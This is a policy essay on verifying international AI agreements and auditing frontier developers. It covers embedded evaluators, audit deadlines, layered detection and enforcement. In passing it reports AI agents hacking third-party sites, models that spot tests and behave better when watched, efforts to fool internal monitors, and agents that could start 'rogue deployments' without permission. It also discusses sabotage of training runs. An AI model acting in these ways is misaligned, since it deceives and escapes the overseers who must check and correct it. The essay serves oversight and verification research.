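Frontier developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or making biological weapons. They guard the model weights against theft, monitor the AI agents they use internally, and report incidents. Some also write a safety case, which is an argument that a model is safe.

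| Practice | What a verifier can observe | What takes expert judgment | What rests on the company's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Questions, answers and scores | Whether testers brought out everything the model can do | That there were no worse results |
| Security of weights | Locks, access lists, the outcome of a staged break-in | Whether a foreign intelligence agency could get in | That nobody has already made a copy |
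| Oversight of internal agents | Monitoring software and samples of its logs | Whether the software would catch subtle sabotage | That it covers every agent |
| Incident reports | The reports, and accounts from outside victims | How serious an incident was and what caused it | That there were no others |
| Safety case | The argument and the evidence it cites | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | That it leaves out nothing important |

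The last column consists mostly of claims that something doesn't exist, which the company can't prove with documents. But a verifier with enough access can test some of the company's other claims directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has tried to defeat the systems OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. In June, METR (2026) judged that disabling or fooling monitors would be very hard for the models of that time. A monitor that survives a real attack deserves more trust than one the company has only described, though a stronger model may find an attack that nobody tried.

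Outsiders are most likely to hear about an incident that affects somebody outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third-party sites, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies paused training on their new models, then largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. If an agent instead tampered with its own company's experiments, no outside victim would be there to report it, so a verifier would have to find the incident in the company's logs or hear about it from a whistleblower.

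Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), gives an example of what a safety case has to establish. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
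- The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
- Its reasoning would give it away if it did.

Someone who can test only the finished model can check the second claim and part of the fourth. The first requires access to the training process, and the third requires records of the model's work at the company.

Outside experts sometimes find fault with these arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of its models automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version. A verifier shouldn't rely on an unsupported conclusion, even though it may be true.

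Anthropic published its next risk report in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR published this view on 5 November, nearly four months after the July date, which is much too late for an early warning to be useful.

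### Showing that a test result is genuine

A low score on a test of hacking ability is reassuring only if the testers had the right model and drew out its full abilities, and the operator then deployed the same model. Scher and Thiergart add that the test must be secure for both sides, since the operator wants to protect its weights and the verifier may want to keep its questions secret.

One solution is to run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that runs only code both sides have approved. Neither side sees the other's secrets. Attestation can then show that the operator deployed the same weights and code that were tested. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this to be available soon, but they doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

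Companies also update their models frequently, and each update changes the fingerprint of the weights. If every change required a new test, testers could not keep up. The parties would need to agree on how much further training a model can receive before it must be tested again.

Drawing out a model's full abilities is harder than identifying the model, because a failure may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. If a model succeeds at breaking into a system in 5% of its attempts, a tester who gives it ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing it fail every time. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 0.6%, and a thief with a copy of the weights could make thousands of attempts.

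A model may also score badly on a weapons test because it refuses questions it could answer, so testers need a version without the refusals. They also need a good harness, the software that is combined with a model to make an AI agent, because testing the model alone may underestimate what the agent can do. Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman said in October that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

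Solaiman also pointed out that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the weights. A treaty would therefore have to specify the test harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget as well as the questions. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage. Even if the tests were standardized and perfect security guaranteed that a score was authentic, the model might still be unsafe.

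### Models that recognize tests and companies that select results

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in real use. Suppose a model misbehaves half the time when it thinks the situation is real, but recognizes 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those. It would misbehave in only two or three of every 100 tests, so the tester would estimate a rate of about 2.5%, when the true rate in similar real situations was 50%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident in this estimate without making it more accurate.

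This problem already complicates the assessment of frontier models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) finds that Anthropic generally represented its evidence clearly in its argument about Claude Opus 4.6. But according to a summary by PulseAugur, METR was concerned that the model's awareness of tests might have weakened the alignment assessment, and that some misbehavior might have gone undetected. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators might soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control over AI.

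Deeper access could include the model's unedited reasoning, which might include a suspicion that it is being tested. Records of its ordinary work may be even better evidence, because ordinary work looks less like a test. But these records contain company research and customer data, so few companies would send them to an outsider.

Companies can also weaken the evidence by choosing which results to publish. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing any given test by luck, a company that runs 20 independent tests has about an 88% chance of getting at least one pass to publish. A verifier can prevent this by agreeing on the tests with the company beforehand and requiring it to report every result.

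It is harder to prevent a company from choosing the most reassuring wording. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, but readers learned how close the estimate was to two only because an outsider had seen both versions.

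### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a plan for slowing AI development that begins with putting outside evaluators inside the companies. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
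3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

The steps don't have to happen in this order. Amodei considers the first step essential for verifying any promise to slow down. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors, and called on governments to require them to do the same.

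The July incident at Hugging Face is a good reason to embed evaluators in AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its public release, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem arose much earlier in development. One of the models involved, OpenAI's internal prototype, might never have reached a pre-release test. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. An evaluator can't learn about these procedures by asking the model questions.

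METR's access to companies has grown quickly. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its draft report, and further private evidence on request. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI.

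METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made these deployments very hard to stop, but METR expected that to change substantially within months. No company had published a comparable assessment of its competitors, and one from a competitor wouldn't have been credible.

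METR also acknowledged that any company could have withdrawn from this exercise without the public finding out. It said that it needed good relations with the companies, which affected how it designed the process and how hard it resisted redactions. It also said that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that wasn't particularly relevant to its main assessment. Each omission may have been reasonable, but a rival government reading the report would wonder what METR had left out.

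By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories agreed on beforehand, but it decides what belongs in them, according to EconoTimes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early discussions with several more organizations, including Hugging Face.

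The first results were mixed. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers still had to trust METR for much of the argument, which is better than having to trust Anthropic but wouldn't satisfy a government that distrusted both.

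Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The two may have similar access, but their powers are very different. Bank supervisors can issue warnings or start enforcement action, and a bank can't send them away if it dislikes their findings. METR can publish its conclusions, but it has no authority to stop a training run. In August 2026, American regulators moved to limit bank examiners' use of warnings and enforcement so that examiners would concentrate on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A similar change would be especially harmful in AI, where a company's procedures are much of what an evaluator needs to check.

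SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit.

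Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since Anthropic invited it in and could presumably ask it to leave. The charge that METR can't act independently looks weaker after November, when METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own warning threshold. But METR's independence would be properly tested only if it reached a conclusion that could stop Anthropic from launching a product.

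Whether embedding works will depend on details that the companies have only begun to settle. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report publicly on what they find. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

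### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their AI systems work as the designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). They also promised to work on preventing their AI tools from hacking into systems in unintended ways. These goals are sensible, but a system that works as its designers intended can still help a terrorist.

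The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines they agreed on. The last column of the table lists what outsiders might be able to check.

| Deadline | Commitment | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The names and duties of its members |
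| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The text of the standards, and signs that staff follow them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance | Minutes of the meeting |

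A company could meet every deadline in the accord without making any model safer. It has to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a report that calls the accord nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord has no penalties for missed deadlines. The accord will still be useful if it gives several companies working relationships with auditors, because a later law could then set the scope of the audits and require publication.

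Illinois already has a law that, unlike the White House accord, makes independent audits of frontier models a legal requirement. SB0315 takes effect in January 2027, and its audit requirement begins in January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. But if AI surpasses human AI researchers during 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the most important decisions may come before the first required audit.

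Laws can require audits before anyone knows how to do them well. Apollo Research warned that giving auditors only shallow access could undermine the aims of the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Making tests compulsory also won't make their results more informative if the model recognizes the tests.

### Auditors and secrets across borders

An auditor under a treaty must be independent of the operator's government as well as the operator. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust an American auditor chosen and paid by an American company, and the US government would have the same concern about a Chinese auditor. An international body could reduce the problem by assigning auditors to companies itself and paying them from a common fund.

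An auditor can depend on a company for access as well as money. For its evaluations and research, METR uses model access and tokens supplied by AI companies. Tokens are the units of text that users normally pay to process. An evaluator that lost this access could no longer do its job properly. The treaty should therefore guarantee access, so that a company can't punish criticism by withdrawing it.

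Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for fear of helping other developers, so it would be very unlikely to let a Chinese evaluator work among its researchers. To prevent leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename (METR, 2026). These rules protect well against carelessness, but not against an evaluator whose government orders them to report what they saw.

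The way bank regulators handle sensitive data offers a partial model. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 American regulators announced they would limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive information, partly by reviewing it on site. They also said they would notify banks of data breaches within 72 hours. Foreign evaluators could read documents only inside the company and leave without copies. They would still remember a valuable algorithm, so the most sensitive checks might have to be done by automated tests in a neutral data center.

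Domestic audits could help even if no foreigners took part. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster argued in a post that the United States should investigate its own companies and subject them to third-party audits before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thinks existing investigations and the Illinois law meet much of this demand. Beijing might not trust the results of an American audit, but it could no longer object that Washington wanted rules only for China.

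Chinese proposals also include "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine the risks of such cooperation. It could advance dangerous capabilities for everyone, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or let one side plant a backdoor in shared equipment. Some safety methods also make models more useful, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

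Tests for weapons capabilities are among the hardest to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon focuses on the steps that would stop most people, so the questions could help a weapons program. Bucknall and colleagues think verification methods and shared protocols may be better subjects for cooperation. They point out that in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized nuclear explosions. The locks made both countries safer, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

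The Center for American Progress would go further and have both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control. Everyone benefits if a rival can better control its own models, but a government would have to decide separately whether to publish each method, because some would also help the rival build better products.

Rivals could begin joint testing with an open-weight model that both can download. American and Chinese teams would each run the same harmless tests, such as checking whether the model stops when told to, and compare their scores. If the scores differed, the teams could look for the cause without exposing secrets. They could later test a commercial model from each country through its public interface. Neither exercise would reveal anything about models that companies haven't released, but the two sides would at least have a common method if they later agreed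 to test those too.

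## Combining the methods and acting on an alarm

Every verification method has gaps. Joint testing of a model doesn't reveal a training run at a site the testers don't know about, satellites miss small sites, power meters don't show what a model is learning, and whistleblowers report only what they know and dare to say. A verifier therefore has to combine several methods and plan how to respond when one of them raises an alarm.

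### Closing every route

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* breaks the job down into four claims, all of which must be true if an operator is keeping to the rules:

- It did the work it declared.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- Its declared chips did no other large job.
- It has no other large collection of chips.

An operator that wants to cheat needs only one false claim to go undetected, and it will choose the one that is hardest to check. Suppose a verifier would catch 90% of secret work at known data centers but only 20% of hidden data centers. The operator would build a hidden one, so the verifier's chance of catching it would be 20%, and better meters at the known sites wouldn't raise that chance. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become the weak point as compute limits fall.

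An operator could also split secret work between its known sites and a hidden one, keeping each part too small to attract attention. The verifier can allow for this by looking for violations half as large as the one it wants to prevent.

Some agreements need only part of this. To enforce a cap on the number of chips each country owns, a verifier has to check only the last claim, because the cap applies whatever the chips are doing. This is a good reason to consider such a cap for a first agreement, although it would restrict harmless uses of AI as much as dangerous ones.

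### The six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* identifies six layers, each a group of similar methods that could check all four claims without help from the other layers. The last column of the table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long it would take to design and install the main parts of each layer.

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
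| Security features in chips | Shows directly what a chip computes | Rivals may not trust the supplier, and flaws in the hardware are permanent | 2–5 years for more secure chips |
| Network taps | Can fit chips already in use | The best versions need redesigned equipment next to the chips | 1–3 years |
| Power meters and other sensors, with recomputation | Can fit chips already in use | Imprecise, and needs a data center both sides trust | 1–3 years for sensors, 1–6 for the data center |
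| Whistleblower programs | Can expose any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Under a year |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with many precedents | Some people lie well | Under a year |
| National intelligence | Works without the operator's consent | Other countries can't easily check the evidence | Under a year |

Chip features would be the most precise layer if they were secure, but their security record is poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in such technologies from itself and its competitor AMD. If someone found a permanent flaw in four million H100s, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A faulty meter or tap would cost much less to replace, which is the main argument for keeping monitoring equipment separate from the chips.

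The layers that rely on people also protect the technical ones. An expert in chip manufacturing who spoke to the researchers said that changing an existing design normally requires several levels of approval and leaves a paper trail. A government that wanted to plant a weakness in its chips would therefore have to involve people who might talk. An operator could hide a data center from satellites by building it underwater, but so few companies know how to do that that an intelligence agency could watch all of them.

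The scheme covers work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running for three months at 40% of full speed perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 16 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Even if all six layers worked as intended, they might miss a violation of that limit. They are much better suited to the 10²⁷ FLOP limits in other proposals.

### What could start at once

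Governments could start a chip register, whistleblower programs and interviews within a year, and their intelligence agencies are already operating. Harack and colleagues agree that methods that rely on people would be quick to set up, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. They are more optimistic than Scher and Thiergart about equipment outside the chips, which they think might take only several months of focused work to design, build and install. They expect new chip features to take several years.

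The difference of a year or more for outside equipment may be due to how much of it a treaty needs. A demonstration at one data center could well be ready in months. But precise measurements may require a sensor on every chip, and a crew that fitted 20,000 sensors a day would need 500 days to reach ten million chips. Fitting one sensor per rack would be faster but less precise.

Both sets of estimates are rough. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments would act with the determination the United States showed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have little confidence in most of their figures. Harack and colleagues make pessimistic assumptions about the technical problem, such as that operators can train models across scattered sites with little loss, but their estimates also depend on governments making a serious effort. That effort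 has hardly begun. Grants for research on FlexHEG, the secure enclosure for AI chips, came to $4.1 million in 2024, about the price of 130 H100s.

How soon states could verify an agreement depends partly on its type. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify that the members of a joint project were using their pooled resources for the agreed purpose. They think rules for rivals' data centers would need five years of preparation, which would end in late 2031 if it began now. That may be too late. Median forecasts that Scher and colleagues cited in 2025 had AI automating AI research between 2028 and 2033, and a newer forecast in Lifland and colleagues' analysis of SB 27 has AI surpassing human AI researchers during 2027. If the newer forecast is even roughly right, the first agreement between rivals would have to rely on registers, inspectors, informants and switching off any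 chips whose work nobody could check.

### How much extra layers help

Suppose three layers would each have a chance of detecting a certain violation: 60%, 50% and 40%. If they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

The verifier would therefore catch the violation 88% of the time, although its best single layer catches only 60%. This is the reason to build several mediocre layers instead of waiting for an excellent one.

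But the layers may share a weakness. All three might rely on the same list of declared sites, or a spy in the verifier's office might tell the operator about all of them. Suppose that 30% of the time the operator has a trick that defeats every layer at once, while each layer's overall success rate stays the same. When there is no such trick, the layers must then catch about 86%, 71% and 57% of violations, and they all miss only 1.7%. The total chance of a miss is:

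0.30 + 0.70 × 0.017 = 0.31

The verifier now catches the violation 69% of the time. The shared weakness has removed about two-thirds of the gain from adding the other layers.

A verifier should therefore choose layers that fail for different reasons, even if that means choosing a weaker one. An informant among the electricians adds much more protection against tampering at a power meter factory than a second meter from that factory does. Harack and colleagues suggest running two technical systems in parallel, one using security features in the chips and the other using separate network equipment, so that a flaw in one needn't affect the other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests publishing some methods so that experts can test them, and keeping others secret so that an operator can't prepare for all of them.

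### Too many false alarms

Extra layers also produce more false alarms. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, more than any inspectorate could investigate.

This figure is extrapolated from one false alarm on one chip that was idle most of the time. If false alarms occur at random, that result is consistent with anywhere from about 30 to 6,300 false alarms an hour across 10,000 chips. Nobody will know the real rate until someone tests the method in a working data center.

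A large training run would set off many alarms at once. Suppose each false alarm lasts a minute. At the rate in Kimpson's test, about 19 of the 10,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment by chance, and the number would almost never reach 50. A secret run on 1,000 chips would raise it to around 1,000 if the monitor worked well. An operator that spread a run of 10²⁴ FLOP over a year would need only about 80 chips, but those 80 would remain in alarm day after day. A verifier should therefore pool the alarms and rank them by how many connected chips they involve and how long they last.

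Pooling works less well when the false alarms have a common cause. A software update could set off thousands at once, and an operator could start a forbidden run on the same day and blame its alarms on the update. The verifier would need advance notice of major changes and new recordings of permitted work after each change.

Even an accurate monitoring system's alarms are usually false if violations are rare. Suppose one of 200 declared data centers is hiding a forbidden run. Each month, the monitoring system flags a guilty site 95% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. It would flag about ten innocent sites along with the guilty one, so a flagged site would have only about a 9% chance of being guilty. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also flagged it, the chance would rise to 64%, and a third would raise it to 97%.

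It makes sense for a verifier to open an inquiry when any one check flags a site, but to accuse the site only when several do. If it accused every site that any check flagged, it would accuse about 28 innocent ones a month. Waiting until all three checks flagged a site would catch the guilty one only 86% of the time.

### From an alarm to a finding

The table shows how such an inquiry might go. The times are illustrative, and a government that wanted to obstruct the process could make most of them much longer.

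| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Technical query | The verifier asks the operator to explain the alarm | 2 days |
| Extra data | The operator supplies more records, and the verifier re-runs more of the work | 5 days |
| Short-notice visit | Inspectors count chips and examine the equipment | 3 days |
| Joint review | Experts from both sides go through the evidence | 14 days |
| Finding | The treaty's governing body decides whether the operator broke the rules | 7 days |
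| Response | Governments agree on a penalty and begin to apply it | 14 days |

The query should resolve many alarms, because they will have an ordinary explanation, such as a failed cooling pump or an undeclared test. Arms control treaties often have a permanent commission of experts for such questions. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972, after their first agreements on missiles. The new American-Chinese channel for AI incidents could carry the first messages, but it has no experts or agreed procedure for resolving alarms.

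If the answer is unsatisfactory, the verifier can apply its usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site, for instance by re-running 3,000 samples of the site's work instead of 300. The IAEA does something similar when it asks a nuclear facility to remeasure its entire stock of material, which is slow and expensive. The prospect of such an inquiry gives operators a reason to keep good records.

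After an alarm, the verifier could ask for more intrusive access than the treaty normally allows. A test that usually reports only whether the operator passed could report more detail. The operator's employees could read the suspicious records and say whether they were accurate, and as a last resort the verifier's experts could read the code. Each step reveals more secrets, so an innocent operator might refuse the later ones, which would make it look guilty.

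The joint review is likely to be hardest when the best evidence comes from spies. A government may be unwilling to show how it learned about a secret data center, and other countries have reason to doubt evidence they can't examine. For example, the United States justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq with intelligence about weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Evidence that inspectors from both sides collected together would be more convincing, even if it was less complete.

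The review must also establish who is responsible. A forbidden run on rented chips might be the fault of the developer, the cloud company or a government that secretly ordered it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their chips or territory. If a government should have noticed a violation and said nothing, others could treat it as complicit. This rule is reasonable for a run on 100,000 chips, but harsh for one that nobody in the government could have been expected to notice.

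The IAEA passes its findings mainly to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto any action against themselves. An AI treaty that used the same route could not punish the two countries whose projects matter most. The treaty's technical body should at least be able to publish its findings without their consent, so that other governments could act on their own.

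### Whether the response comes in time

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough material for one bomb after deciding to do so. American negotiators wanted the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to keep that time at a year or more, so that other governments could detect a violation and respond before Iran had a weapon. An AI treaty also needs to leave governments enough time to detect a violation and respond to it.

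The steps in the table take 45 days. In that time, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could complete 15 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. A million could repeat Grok 4's training run three times, while 100,000 could complete less than a third of it. The process is therefore much too slow to stop a violation of the lowest proposed limit, but it might stop a frontier training run on 100,000 chips if the alarm came early.

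One forbidden run doesn't necessarily give the violator a dangerous lead. The size of the lead depends more on how quickly the violator can turn the new model into further advances. Suppose it uses AI to do research at four times the normal speed while everyone else keeps to a halt. After 45 days, it would have made about six months of normal progress, which is as long as the lead Scher and colleagues thought American companies had over their nearest Chinese competitor in 2025. At twenty times the normal speed, 45 days would produce almost two and a half years of progress.

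A treaty can improve the margin by slowing violations down. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that takes 10,000 H100s about three days would then take most of a year, leaving time for the full inquiry to finish. No single method slows a run that much, but slow connections, frequent memory erasure and a low cap on unmonitored chips might do so together.

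The verifier could also require the operator to switch off the suspicious chips until the inquiry ends. This precautionary pause would halt any prohibited work on those chips at a known site. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100, it would cost about $480,000 a day for 10,000 chips and $48 million a day for a million, not counting losses to customers who depended on them. Pausing ten innocent sites of 10,000 chips each for the full 45 days would cost about $216 million. The verifier should therefore reserve pauses for alarms that a second check has confirmed, and the treaty could set up a fund to compensate innocent operators.

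### Switching off chips, cutting supplies and sanctions

If the inquiry finds a violation, the most direct response is to keep the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort for monitored sites, since the operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. Inspectors can easily confirm the shutdown. As Scher and Thiergart note, AI chips stacked on a table clearly aren't training anything. Shutting down a whole building would also cut off any hospitals or banks that used its other computers, so operators should keep AI chips separate from ordinary ones.

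A shutdown requires the cooperation of the government that controls the building, unless the chips need licenses that other countries can withhold. It doesn't affect chips at hidden sites or destroy copies of a model that the violator has already trained. It is therefore a good response to a company that broke its own government's rules but a poor one to a government that has decided to leave the treaty.

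Other countries could stop selling chips to the violator, which would hurt more over time. If everyone else's computing power continued to grow 2.5-fold a year and the violator's stopped growing, the violator would have 40% of what it would otherwise have had after one year and 16% after two. But its existing chips would keep working, so the penalty would do little to stop a project that needed only a few more months. The penalty would also be one-sided, because most of the chip supply chain is in countries friendly to the United States. China would need another way to punish an American violation, such as withholding the rare earth metals that American industry needs.

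Broader sanctions have the same problem of speed, and sanctions against the United States or China would badly damage the countries that imposed them. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions mainly as a way to persuade reluctant countries to join. A coalition led by both powers could probably make sanctions work against a smaller state, but it would be much harder to punish either power.

If one government violates the agreement, the simplest penalty is for the other to stop complying too. This needs no vote, and the violator knows the other side can do it. If both governments prefer a mutual halt to a race, the threat of restarting the race gives each a reason to keep its promise. But carrying out the threat would end the agreement, so it is too severe a response to a minor or doubtful violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests partial penalties for those. Without them,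 a country could commit a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to justify abandoning the treaty.

### Threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a much harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and escalating to missile strikes on its data centers if necessary. The threat of sabotage would deter states from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in roughly this position, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage.

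The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on a treaty or the violator's consent. A government that would never let inspectors in might still hold back if it expected to lose a $44 billion data center. The threat could also give both sides a reason to accept inspections, to prove they weren't doing anything worth attacking.

But a saboteur has to know about a project to attack it, so the threat is weakest against small hidden sites, which verifiers are also least likely to find. An attack might destroy the chips but leave copies of the model intact elsewhere. False alarms would become far more dangerous, and few people would want to bomb a data center if there were only a 9% chance that its operator was breaking the rules. An attack on the territory of a nuclear power could also start a war, so the target might not believe the threat.

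Cyberattacks are less likely to start a war, but Harack and colleagues point out that states often can't tell who carried one out. A training run can also fail because of an ordinary bug. A government that expected sabotage might blame a rival for the failure and retaliate.

The threat of sabotage could also damage verification. A country that feared attack would have good reason to bury its data centers, scatter them or keep them off the register, since an attacker could use the register to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, but each also had weapons, such as those on submarines, that the other couldn't easily find and destroy. AI projects have no obvious equivalent. Sabotage may be worth keeping as a last resort against an open violation, but it would be a poor substitute for inspections.

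### Does imperfect detection still deter?

A government deciding whether to cheat has to weigh what it would gain by succeeding against what it would lose if others found out. If discovery also deprives it of the gain, cheating is a bad bet whenever the chance of detection is greater than:

gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If the gain from cheating is worth 10 and the loss from being caught is 20, a 33% chance of detection is enough to deter it. The three independent layers in the earlier example, which together catch 88% of violations, would deter cheating if the gain was less than about seven times the loss. With the shared weakness, they would deter it only if the gain was less than about twice the loss.

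Deterrence may work better than this suggests, for three reasons. A government can't know the real chance of detection, especially if the verifier keeps some methods secret, and it may prefer not to gamble. Secrecy also limits what a project can achieve. It has to use fewer chips, hire only trusted people and avoid publishing or selling anything, so it may make too little progress to justify the risk. Finally, the chance of detection grows the longer the project runs. A verifier with a 10% chance of discovering a project each month has a 72% chance of doing so within a year.

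If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, the gain from a violation would be much larger. With a gain of 1,000 and a loss of still only 20, deterrence would require a 98% chance of detection, which no system described so far could guarantee. Even certain detection wouldn't deter a violator that could win before anyone responded, because it would keep the gain and could ignore the penalty. With a gain this large, the speed of detection and response matters more than the penalty.

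Fear, like ambition, can lead a government to cheat. A government that wants to comply may still worry about the 12% of violations that its own verifiers would miss. If it thinks losing the race would end its independence, it may start a small secret project as insurance, and its rival may do so for the same reason.

How reliable verification must be therefore depends largely on what governments believe they would gain by cheating. Scher and Thiergart point out that a country may be tempted to cheat because it would keep most of the benefits of more capable AI while the whole world shared the risk of catastrophe. A leader who thinks the risk is small will consider those benefits worth a great deal of danger. One who agrees with MIRI that a superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, including its builders, has nothing to gain by building it first. If leaders on both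 sides believe this, even a system that misses a fair number of violations might be enough. If either leader thinks the technology is controllable and would give a decisive advantage, the system would have to catch nearly every violation within weeks, which verifiers are far from being able to do.
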